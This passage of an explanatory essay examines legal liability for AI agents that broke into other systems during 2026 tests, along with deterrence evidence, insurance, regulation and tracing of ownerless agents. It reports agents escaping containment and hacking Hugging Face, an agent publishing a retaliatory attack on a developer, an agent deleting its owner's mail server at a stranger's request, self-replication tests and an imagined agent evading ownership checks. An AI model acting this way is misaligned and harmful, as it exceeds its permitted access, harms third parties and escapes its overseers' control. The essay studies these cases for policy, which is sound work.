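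A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI did intend its agents to break into something, and that they hit the wrong target. Criminal law sometimes accepts this kind of argument. Someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. But OpenAI's intended target was its own test software, so the company is more like a person who fires at a paper target and kills somebody walking behind it. That person isn't a murderer, though a jury might well convict them of manslaughter.

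If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and a patient died, a state prosecutor could consider manslaughter, which doesn't require anyone to have intended the access. The prosecutor would still have to show recklessness, meaning that particular people knew of a risk to life and ignored it. So criminal law may be better suited to a deadly intrusion than to the intrusions that have happened so far.

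Whether OpenAI was reckless is also disputed. Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that it was not, because removing safeguards is standard practice when testing what a model can do, and OpenAI had tried to contain the model. The agents also relied on previously unknown flaws in the containment.

These are good points about the design of the test, but they are weaker on the decision to resume it in July. By then, agents had escaped their limits more than once. OpenAI also had systems for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run them on this test. It estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A civil jury could easily call this careless. To call it reckless, a criminal jury would need evidence that the people who restarted the test knew about the earlier escapes and understood them. OpenAI denies that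 they did. The case against Anthropic and Meta is weaker still, since neither seems to have known that its test environment was connected to the internet.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to weaken a safeguard, including who approved it and what containment they relied on. A company that weighed the risk sensibly can use this record in its defense. A prosecutor could use it just as well if it showed that someone had described the danger and a manager had gone ahead anyway.

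### Can a company still say it did not know?

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it had no idea its agents might behave this way. After a second, third or fourth case, he argues, any further case is at least "knowing".

His argument cannot apply to most of the intrusions that the companies disclosed in the summer. Anthropic's began in April, before any company had announced such a case. The argument is much stronger for later tests, but it treats two kinds of knowledge as the same. A company may know that agents sometimes break into other computers without knowing at the time that its own agent is doing so. The Justice Department's guidance concerns knowledge of the particular access, so general knowledge would probably not be enough for the hacking offence.

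General knowledge should matter a good deal in cases of negligence and recklessness. It makes it very hard to argue in a negligence case that the harm was unforeseeable, and Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that people will start treating intrusions by AI agents as foreseeable risks. It also helps to prove recklessness, which depends on awareness of a risk rather than of a particular event. A company that repeated OpenAI's test today with the same monitoring gap would have a much weaker defence than OpenAI has.

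### When a vague goal is convenient

The companies do not seem to have wanted these intrusions. But other people may find it useful to have an agent that breaks rules without being told to, and if the law depends on intent, they could benefit from keeping their instructions vague.

Experiments by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues suggest how strong the temptation is. Their 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw the results of die rolls and were paid more for reporting higher numbers, so they could cheat by reporting a higher number than they had seen.

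When people reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had a machine report for them and had to write explicit rules for it, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12% to 16% were. People also cheated more when they could steer the machine by choosing its training data. All three ways of instructing the machine could produce false reports, but only writing rules required people to state the lie explicitly.

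In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. They did not consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Specific warnings against cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

The stakes were small, and lying about dice is very different from breaking into a company. The participants could also see quite clearly what the profit setting would do. A jury could infer an intention to cheat from someone's choice of the maximum profit setting, but it could infer much less from a manager who tells an agent to find out what a competitor charges, hopes nothing goes wrong and doesn't ask how it got the figures. A rule based on what the manager should have expected would remove most of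 the advantage of not asking.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed something close to that rule. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and they had introduced it by 1 October, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. As 葉 summarises the bill, it treats two groups differently:

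- An *operator*, who runs an agent, would be liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A *developer* would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

Both would face criminal as well as civil liability. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for conspiracy and attempts. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

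The Hugging Face intrusion would easily meet one part of the developer's rule. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny that it should have known they might have some. The same will soon be true of every leading developer, so this part of the test will exclude almost nobody. The outcome will depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were "reasonable".

Courts ask what a defendant should have known in negligence cases, but under Hawley's bill a prison sentence could depend on the answer. Hawley had presented the bill as one about reckless design. "Should have known" is a lower standard than recklessness because it covers people who never thought about the danger. American law does sometimes punish carelessness as a crime, but mostly when somebody has died, as when prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide after the Uber crash. Applying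 the lower standard to a data breach would be a large step. Congress could reduce the unfairness by keeping that standard for civil claims and requiring recklessness for criminal charges.

The rule for operators seems better suited to the problem of vague goals. The manager who doesn't ask would escape conviction if the court required proof of a definite plan, but not if the manager only had to know that the agent was taking serious risks with other people's systems. Much would depend on how a court read "knowingly" next to "recklessly". OpenAI was both developer and operator in July, so a prosecutor in a similar case could choose the charge that was easier to prove.

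Even if the bill passes, it could not support a criminal charge over the 2026 intrusions, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law made after the act.

### Civil powers and the inquiries so far

Ohm does not rely mainly on criminal law. He told senators that state negligence and product liability law might already apply, and Roll Call reports that he praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations. He also wants Congress to impose strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He would prefer a clear statute to years of what he called, in remarks to Liu, "confusing case law." Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would suit the Hugging Face case well, because the agents did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

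The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices without proving intent, and Ohm thinks these could include failures to control AI agents. A company that promised secure testing and didn't provide it might have deceived the public, even if it didn't mean to. But an unfair practice has to injure consumers, and a break-in at a company's servers doesn't fit that description well. For a first violation of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct, and it can seek heavy penalties only if the company breaks the order.

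In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives but has not announced a penalty so far. The investigation may show how broadly Ferguson, who doubts that new laws are needed, thinks existing laws apply.

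*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's attorney general has opened an inquiry into OpenAI, but that nobody had brought criminal charges by 13 October. Four months earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. An order can change the priority of such cases, but it can't change what makes the access a crime. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. The offence doesn't require malice, but prosecutors rarely hurry to bring a difficult case when the victim isn't angry.

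States can do more than fine companies. Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor who once investigated companies for New York's attorney general, points to the power to dissolve a corporation that repeatedly breaks the law. She told Marcus (2026), in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, that too many people treat such companies as beyond the reach of current law. Dissolving a company of OpenAI's size is hard to imagine, and a state would first have to prove the repeated violations. Florida's attorney general has asked for more usable penalties. Under the proposal described in Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, a company whose chatbot takes part in a crime would face heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors.

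On 29 September, a private group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants no money, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The order would require OpenAI to follow a rule that already exists, but if another intrusion followed, a judge could ask what the company had done to comply and would not need to find an employee who had meant to break in.

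## Does liability prevent harm, and where does it stop?

The lawsuit over OpenAI's intrusions asks for a court order and no money, but the narrow claim depends mostly on the threat of damages. Bessent and Sacks expect AI companies that could owe large damages to take more care. Nobody has measured whether liability has this effect on AI companies, but economists have measured its effect on drivers, employers and doctors, usually by comparing places where the law changed with places where it didn't.

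### Roads

By 1975, 16 American states had adopted no-fault car insurance. Under no-fault, each person's own insurer pays and the law restricts lawsuits, so carelessness costs a driver less than under negligence law. If liability makes people drive carefully, road deaths should have risen in these states.

Most of the states that adopted no-fault also made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the effects of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that required insurance but kept ordinary liability. Using data from 1970 to 1998, they estimated that no-fault increased road deaths by about 6%. When they used only a four-year window around each change, the estimate was smaller and could have been due to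 chance, but they also had far less data.

A 1982 study by Elisabeth Landes also found more deaths under no-fault, but two researchers who repeated the work with more years of data found the opposite, and some later studies found no clear effect. In a 2015 review for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom counted nearly a dozen attempts to answer the question and called the evidence mixed. Even if the 6% figure is right, the effect is modest. Drivers have other reasons to be careful, including their own safety.

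### Workplaces

Early in the twentieth century, an injured American worker usually had to prove that the employer was negligent to win compensation, and could still lose if, for example, a fellow worker had caused the accident. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, calculate that the family of a worker killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings under the old system. Most of the new laws provided payments worth two to eight years' earnings.

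Employers therefore had much more to lose from an accident, but the results differed by industry. One study of 26 states between 1900 and 1940 found that the new laws reduced deaths from machinery. A second researcher, who added more controls, found a smaller reduction and could not rule out that the laws had no effect. Fishback's study of 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930 linked workers' compensation to a 28% higher death rate in coal mining.

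Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents cheaply. A factory owner could put guards on the machines and watch dozens of workers from a catwalk. A miner worked alone, often far from any supervisor, and was paid by how much coal he loaded, so time spent propping up the roof reduced his earnings. Once his family could count on compensation, it was easier for him to take risks. The mine owner found it cheaper to pay for the extra accidents than to hire enough supervisors to prevent them.

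A later study suggests that workers' compensation can have a large overall effect on safety. In *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that American workplace death rates in the early 1980s would have been more than 20% higher without it.

### Hospitals

The evidence on doctors is weaker. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), by Michelle Mello and colleagues, reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link and five found limited evidence.

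*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, objected that the review had grouped studies of subtle changes in the law with studies of claims and insurance premiums, which might have hidden a real effect. It also said that doctors often don't know when the law has changed. If so, a change in the law is a poor test of whether the fear of being sued affects them.

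Studies using more recent methods still disagree. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied states that limited damages for pain and suffering, and found more preventable injuries in their hospitals afterwards. An earlier version of the paper, which Engstrom describes, put the increase at 10% to 15% in five states, compared with 26 that had no new limits. But Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found no decline in quality after similar limits.

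Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied a rare case of complete immunity from liability. American soldiers cannot sue over careless treatment in military hospitals, but they can sue civilian ones. When military hospitals closed and soldiers had to use civilian ones, the researchers could compare care with and without immunity. Immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

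Malpractice law may be a poor test of liability in general, because careless doctors pay so little of the cost of the injuries they cause. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims goes unpaid. When a claim succeeds, insurance usually covers it, and doctors' premiums rarely depend on their own records.

### What this suggests about AI companies

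In some ways, liability is likely to influence AI companies more than doctors or drivers. They have lawyers who follow changes in the law, and a single decision about a model affects every customer. They also care about their reputations. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that bad publicity from a lawsuit can deter companies more than the damages do.

The history of workers' compensation is probably the best guide. It shows that making one party pay works when that party can prevent the harm cheaply. A developer that can stop its agent from deleting the last copy of a file is in the same position as the factory owner who could install machine guards. But the developer cannot easily control which passwords a customer gives the agent. If the developer had to pay for every lost archive, the storage firm might take less care with its passwords, as the miner did with his roof props. Reducing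 the payment when the firm was careless would weaken this effect.

Frakes and Jena also found signs that care improved when the law began to require higher clinical standards. If the same is true of AI, a clear legal definition of careful work may matter more than how much a careless company has to pay.

All this evidence comes from frequent accidents with limited costs. Insurers could price the risk, courts heard thousands of cases, and most defendants or their insurers could pay. None of it shows how a company responds to a small chance of a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth.

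### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose an AI company worth $1 billion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million. A $20 million precaution that halves the risk would save society $50 million in expectation, so it is worth buying.

The company, however, cannot lose more than the $1 billion it has. Halving the risk reduces its expected loss by only 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $0.5 million, so it does not spend the $20 million. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof* because it cannot pay what a court would award, so the threat of an award doesn't fully deter it. A larger award would make no difference, because $100 billion is already 100 times what the company can pay.

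The precaution becomes worth its price to the company only if the company has $40 billion at stake:

| Amount the company would lose in a disaster | What the precaution saves it | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 million | No |
| $5 billion | $2.5 million | No |
| $40 billion | $20 million | Breaks even |
| $100 billion | $50 million | Yes |

These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so buying the precaution could remove the whole 1-in-1,000 risk of ruin instead of half of it. That doubles the saving to $1 million, which is still far too little. Even Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence.

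Liability can even make such a company more reckless after a first disaster. Suppose it has caused $3 billion of harm and expects to lose everything at a trial two years away. A rushed launch with a small chance of earning $5 billion could save it, and if the launch causes another disaster, the owners are no worse off. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and thinks it especially worrying in an industry already racing to build more powerful systems.

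The largest AI companies are worth far more than $1 billion, so they would buy the precaution in this example. But a loss of several trillion dollars would put them in the same position. Smaller companies and people who adapt free models may have very little to lose.

### Compulsory insurance

One solution is to require every developer to buy insurance for the full $100 billion. An insurer that understood the risk would charge a company about $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it, plus the insurer's own costs. The company would then spend $20 million on the precaution to save $50 million in premiums.

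This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Early workers' compensation insurers did this fairly well by inspecting mines and factories and charging the safer ones less. When insurers can't observe care, insurance can increase accidents, because the policyholder no longer bears their cost. Cohen and Dehejia estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased road deaths by about 2%. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states between 1982 and 2006, found more road deaths where the law required drivers to buy more cover.

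The drivers in these studies differ somewhat from the AI company, because insurance reduces a driver's fear of having to pay, while a company facing a $100 billion loss has little of that fear to begin with. An insurer covering that whole loss would have good reason to inspect the company. The harder problem is pricing a kind of disaster that has never happened, and insurers probably would not sell one company anything close to $100 billion of cover. A legal minimum of $5 billion of cover would help many victims of smaller accidents but leave the company in the second row of the table.

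Most insurers currently hardly price AI risks. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), describes "silent AI" cover, in which an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes losses caused by AI. According to a report cited there, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is of this kind. Under such a policy, the insurer may pay for an AI agent's mistake, but the premium gives the insured firm no reason to prevent one.

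Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses, written by the data company Verisk, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers instead sell special cover for AI. Some at Lloyd's of London, for example, offer policies through the start-up Armilla for claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Anat Lior, a law professor who also advises an insurance company, told Douglas that insurers usually deal with silent cover only after a large loss, and that she expects one soon.

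### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who argues for strict liability, proposes that companies pay for the risk of an AI catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that suggests the company was also risking a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. He would drop the usual requirement that someone was malicious or reckless.

Suppose the company also has a 1-in-5 chance of a near miss, such as an agent that breaks into a utility's network and does $1 million of damage before someone stops it. The company could pay only $1 billion of the $100 billion in harm from a disaster, so the expected harm it would never pay for is 0.001 × $99 billion, or $99 million. To recover that sum from near misses, a court would have to charge $99 million ÷ 0.2, or $495 million, in punitive damages for each one. If the precaution halves the chance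 of both a near miss and a disaster, it now saves the company $49.5 million in punitive damages and $0.5 million in disaster losses. The $50 million total equals the saving to society, so the company buys the precaution.

The proposal works only if near misses are fairly common. If the company's chance of having one were only 1 in 100, the award would have to be $9.9 billion, which the company also could not pay. The precaution would then save the company about $5.5 million, and it would again choose not to pay for it. The proposal also assumes that the same precaution prevents both kinds of accident. A company might instead find a cheap way to avoid small, visible break-ins that does nothing to prevent the disaster.

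The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and $495 million would be 495 times the damage in this example. Someone also has to sue, and a victim as forgiving as Hugging Face may not.

Still, only this one of these repairs tries to give a company a financial reason to avoid a disaster that would leave nobody to collect damages.

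### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires the operator of a large nuclear plant to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million for each reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims.

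The shared layer gives operators a reason to worry about each other's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and rates every plant. AI companies know more about each other's work than most regulators do, so a similar pool might have unusually well-informed inspectors. But the companies would be inspecting their rivals' secrets, and they would probably need some of the relief from antitrust law that Amodei asked for.

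In the example, a $16 billion pool would not be enough, because a $20 million precaution by one company would save the whole industry only $8 million. The richest AI companies could afford a much larger pool, but the Act's ceiling on payments is also a kind of subsidy, because operators don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The nuclear industry has never relied on the pool alone. Reactors need a licence to run, and government inspectors check them.

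### Reasons not to look

Each of these repairs requires someone to know the risk. For frontier AI, that is mostly the developer, and Ramakrishnan thinks liability gives developers a reason not to investigate the risk.

Suppose a developer tests whether its agents would ever delete the last copy of a file, and finds that they would. Its report could become the clinic's best evidence in a later lawsuit. The report would help show that the agent could have caused the loss, and that the company knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. If the developer never runs the test, the clinic has to prove all of this itself. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same temptation to avoid testing. Engstrom reports a similar worry in medicine, where many experts think that fear of lawsuits makes doctors hide their mistakes.

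Negligence law treats skipping an obvious test as careless, but this helps less with dangers that nobody outside the developer has thought of, which are the ones society most needs the developer to look for. Under strict liability, the developer would still have a reason to avoid creating evidence that its agent caused the loss, and proof that it knew of the danger could still increase what it had to pay.

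Events in 2026 were more encouraging than one would expect from this argument, since Anthropic searched for break-ins and disclosed some that the victims had not noticed. But it now faces an FTC investigation, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to search.

Ramakrishnan considers several ways for legislatures to reward honesty. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could have to pay personally if they had not hired such investigators, or if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. He doubts that these penalties would be enough, because they apply only after a successful lawsuit, and a company that hides a problem well enough avoids them.

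A *safe harbour* protects companies from lawsuits in return for openness. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes one version in which developers of AI agents would receive immunity if they accepted outside audits and published information about their safety practices. They could then look for problems without creating evidence against themselves. However, victims such as the clinic would lose their claim, even against a company that had passed a superficial audit. Haykel therefore also considers a fund that pays victims regardless of fault, and suggests combining the approaches.

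A simple duty to report seems better than either. If the law punishes a company for hiding a dangerous test result, even when nobody is hurt, the company has a reason to disclose it. California and federal authorities punished Cruise for giving an incomplete account of a crash. But a company can't report the results of tests it never ran, so the law would also have to require the tests.

### The case for rules before the harm

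Shavell, the economist who developed the argument about activity levels, also explained in the 1980s when liability works better than regulation and when regulation works better. Liability is better when companies know more about their risks than the government does, because they can then choose the cheapest precautions. Regulation is better when a company cannot pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue it successfully. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, which is a reason to use both liability and regulation.

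A regulator that knows which precaution to require can get the $1 billion company to take it. Suppose the regulator sets a $50 million fine for omitting the precaution and inspects often enough to have an even chance of catching the omission. The expected fine is then $25 million, so the company would spend the $20 million on the precaution. The fine deters the company where damages of $100 billion did not, because the company can afford the fine and would pay it before any disaster.

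Regulation can fail because the regulator doesn't know which precaution to require, sets the rule badly, or listens too closely to the companies it oversees, as Hawley feared in 2023. Knight Capital shows that a company can also approve its own controls without noticing that they don't work. To address both problems, Ramakrishnan proposes starting with a limited set of rules. Developers would have to investigate and reduce the dangers of their own systems, and officials or independent experts would have the legal power to check that they did it properly. In a 2025 article with Dean Ball, he argued that finding out how large the risks are may be the most important job of such regulation for now.

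This is a strong case against the narrow claim. A company that cannot pay for a disaster, and may lose money by looking for its causes, needs a reason to prevent it other than liability after the harm. The wide claim still holds, because every duty Ramakrishnan proposes falls on a company or the people who run it.

### Rules in force and under discussion

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce any serious risks to the public, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

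The Act has separate rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. These were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year. They would probably do little for the clinic anyway, because the Act does not class cutting cloud costs as high-risk.

In the United States, the states have acted first. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report certain incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. Ramakrishnan points out that both laws cover a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it, but the duty to prevent this still belongs to the developer.

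These laws set a high threshold. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company might not have to report an intrusion that hurts nobody. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, which is not much for a company that spends billions on a model. In the example, the company would not buy the $20 million precaution just to avoid that penalty.

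Congress has not passed a comparable law. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune (the majority leader) and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

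The power to block a release would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was testing a model it never meant to release. A duty that also covered internal testing, as Hobbhahn recommended to the Senate, might have stopped it. The draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect would depend on how much it kept of California's and New York's current requirements.

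## Agents with no reachable owner, and rules for the AI system itself

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other alleged cyberattacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the complaint as accusing the company of endangering the public by testing highly capable models without enough safeguards, and of misleading people about its safety work. Whatever the court decides, California knew whom to sue. Fines, compulsory insurance and testing duties also require a known person or company, because a regulator has to address its order to somebody.

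Some agents may have no owner, or none that a court can find. Harm from such an agent would be the best evidence against the wide claim, so it matters which cases have happened and which are hypothetical.

### Real and imagined cases

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a popular software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent, which Shambaugh called "untraceable, unaccountable", then wrote and published a 1,100-word attack on him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he used activity records to show that the agent had worked for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously, but he couldn't tell whether someone had told it to retaliate.

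The operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment", ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between several AI models. The agent therefore had an owner, but Shambaugh could not name them in a complaint. American courts can order a website to identify an anonymous user, but few people would pay for a lawsuit to find out who insulted them.

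Someone abroad who runs a downloaded model on their own computer is harder to reach, because no AI company has a log of what the model did and a foreign court may not help. People already run models this way. The legal difficulty is much the same as with any foreign hacker.

Some agents also pay their own costs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to pay for computing, and create successor agents. Such agents can run inside sealed hardware that generates their passwords and keeps those passwords secret even from the person who launched the agents. But people launched Spore.fun, so it isn't evidence that an agent has harmed somebody and left no one to sue.

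An agent that outlives its owner is still hypothetical. Hu and Fangting imagine an owner who dies or loses the passwords, or an organisation whose members lose interest in the agent it owns. The agent keeps paying for its computing from its wallet. If the money runs out, the agent merely freezes, and anyone can revive it years later by adding funds.

An agent that spreads by copying itself would be the hardest to stop. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report tests at Anthropic in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed every step of copying themselves under simplified conditions. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and think that models able to spread across cheap devices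 such as television boxes may follow soon after. The copies might take days to double in number, but there would be no central computer to switch off. The forecast is based on tests, and nobody has reported such an outbreak.

### How a court reached Ooki DAO

The closest precedent for suing a body with nobody in charge is a case that the CFTC, the American futures regulator, brought in September 2022 over software that let people borrow money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. A company called bZeroX ran the software until August 2021, when its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO. This is a group, often with no managers or office, whose members use digital tokens to vote on how to run a piece of software. The group later took the name Ooki DAO. One founder had presented the handover as a way to make the company unable to comply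 with regulators' orders.

The regulator settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO in a federal court in California. The regulator had no address for the DAO, so it submitted the legal papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Cryptocurrency groups objected that the DAO was a technology and could not be sued. In December 2022 Judge William Orrick ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a category that includes clubs and other groups not registered as companies. He also told the regulator to serve at least one identifiable token holder if it could, and it served Bean and Kistner. Nobody defended the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website to close.

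The case suggests that calling a group "decentralised" will not necessarily put it beyond a court's reach. But the court could treat Ooki DAO as an association because people had joined it and voted. The regulator argued that token holders who voted were members and personally answerable for what the group did. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented because she saw no legal basis for making people liable merely for voting. If every token had belonged to another AI agent, there would have been no person, such as Bean or Kistner, to serve with the lawsuit.

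The precedent has other limits. No one argued the DAO's side at the final stage, and no higher court reviewed the reasoning. A judge can also close a website much more easily than anyone can remove a program from a blockchain. Such software runs on a blockchain, which is a shared record kept on thousands of computers.

### Keeping a person attached to each agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement may not work well for agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal systems that make agents visible. Most proposals of this kind try to connect each agent to a person or company, so they fit the wide claim.

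Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to let customers use the shopping agents and other assistants they choose, and in return the companies behind those agents would have to register with the FTC. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

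The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require a provider to register before its agent used a platform's interface. The provider could vouch for itself when registering, and the FTC would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. People who run their own agents would count as providers. Agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions, and the FTC could remove a provider from the register for breaking the rules.

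The draft bill covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Users could see the records and tell the agent to delete them, but outsiders would have no right to see them. The bill would therefore do little for someone in Shambaugh's position. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that it does not cover agents that control a user's browser and act as if they were the user, and leaves open who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority.

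Registration helps only if the agent's owner registers. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to trace an agent without its owner's cooperation. Suppose an agent is running an email scam. An investigator replies with a message containing an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. If the agent passes the message to a model on an AI company's servers, the code appears in the company's logs next to the customer's account. The investigator tells the company roughly when the agent read the message, so the company searches only the logs from those minutes.

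A careful criminal could use software to remove odd codes before the model sees them, so the researchers also hide signals in something the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing such a signal would make the agent worse at the scam. They found that the simple codes worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide, and that the subtler signals held up against attempts to evade them.

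This method could have saved time in July, when Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic that the agents belonged to OpenAI. But it requires an agent that is still active and an AI company that keeps logs and cooperates. If the operator switches between models, as MJ Rathbun's did, the investigator might have to ask several companies. The search also identifies only an account, which a criminal may have opened under a false name.

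Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a broader register, in which each AI agent is a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Businesses could then refuse to deal with unregistered agents, much as Weinstock suggested that a bank could turn away an agent without a collar.

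An agent may not obey its registered owner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's mail server because someone else asked it to. The registered owner may also be a sham. In a speculative story, Hu and Fangting imagine a 2035 rule that every agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir, and then look for ways around it. Criminals fake the owner's death to steal the agent, so the designers add more witnesses and identity checks. The agent then hires people to pass the checks and names a wallet of its own as the heir. In real life, people already use paid stand-ins to hide who controls a company.

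| Measure | What it can trace | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration under the AI AGENT Act draft | An agent using a large platform's official interface, to its provider | Agents on smaller sites, and those that operate a user's browser |
| Signals planted in messages | An active agent, to an account with the company hosting its model | Models on private computers, and the person behind a false account |
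| A general register of agents | A registered agent, to a named person or company | Unregistered agents and paid stand-ins |
| Identity checks by hosting and payment firms | Whoever rents the computers or withdraws the money | Hijacked computers, and networks that no company runs |

The checks on hosting and payment firms may matter most for an agent without an owner, because an agent that covers its own costs has to pay somebody. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to do the same for foreign customers. Hu and Fangting note that websites can refuse to list an agent's products, and that companies issuing cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar can freeze its funds. They compare this to quarantine because it cuts the agent off without destroying it.

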